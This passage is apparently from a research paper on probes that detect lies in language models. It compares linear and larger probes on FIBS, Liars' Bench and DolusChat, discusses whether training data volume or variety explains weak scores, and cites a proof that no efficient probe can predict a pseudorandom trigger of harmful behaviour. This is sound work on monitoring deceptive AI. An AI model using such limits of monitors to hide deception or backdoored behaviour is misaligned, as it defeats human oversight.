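All twelve changes are positive, and nine have confidence intervals that exclude zero, but most are tiny for a fourfold increase in data. The exception is the larger gain for the multilayer probe on Kimi K3. That result depends on a single sample of 39,000 transcripts and on settings that suited this model poorly, so one bad training run could account for much of it. On Qwen, the larger probes gained more than the linear one, as expected if larger probes need more data, but Nemotron showed no such pattern.

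Too little training data is a poor explanation for the low scores on Liars' Bench. Random error from a small training set would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not consistently down to 0.13. Training on more examples of the same lies would probably give a more precise estimate of the same unsuitable direction. The linear probe of Natarajan and colleagues also reached 0.984 on lies about being human or an AI, with a training set of simple facts and the right kind of instructions. They used a different language model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that detecting this kind of lie doesn't require a huge training set.

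Too little training data could still explain why the polynomial probe trailed logistic regression on Mistral. The polynomial probe has more parameters to fit, and Oldfield and colleagues had far more data when they found gains. But it beat logistic regression on Gemma with the same number of DolusChat examples, so the amount of data can't be the only factor.

Variety made less difference in FIBS than one might expect from the results of Liu and colleagues. With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of task families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Most families use the same follow-up format as the test, so training a probe on just a few may be enough. The format could therefore matter more than volume or variety, although a follow-up question alone wasn't enough in the Liars' Bench experiment.

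Larger probes also have a theoretical limit. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, proves that when a pseudorandom rule triggers a model's harmful behaviour, no polynomial-time probe, linear or not, can predict the trigger meaningfully better than chance. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

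An experiment combining the two studies could separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its content. Researchers would train logistic regression, a polynomial probe and an axial probe on 1,000, 10,000 and 150,000 FIBS transcripts, then test them all on the same four parts of Liars' Bench with the same language model. If logistic regression did well with only 1,000 transcripts, the content of the training data would be the better explanation. If only the larger probes kept improving with more data, capacity would matter too, but only with enough examples.
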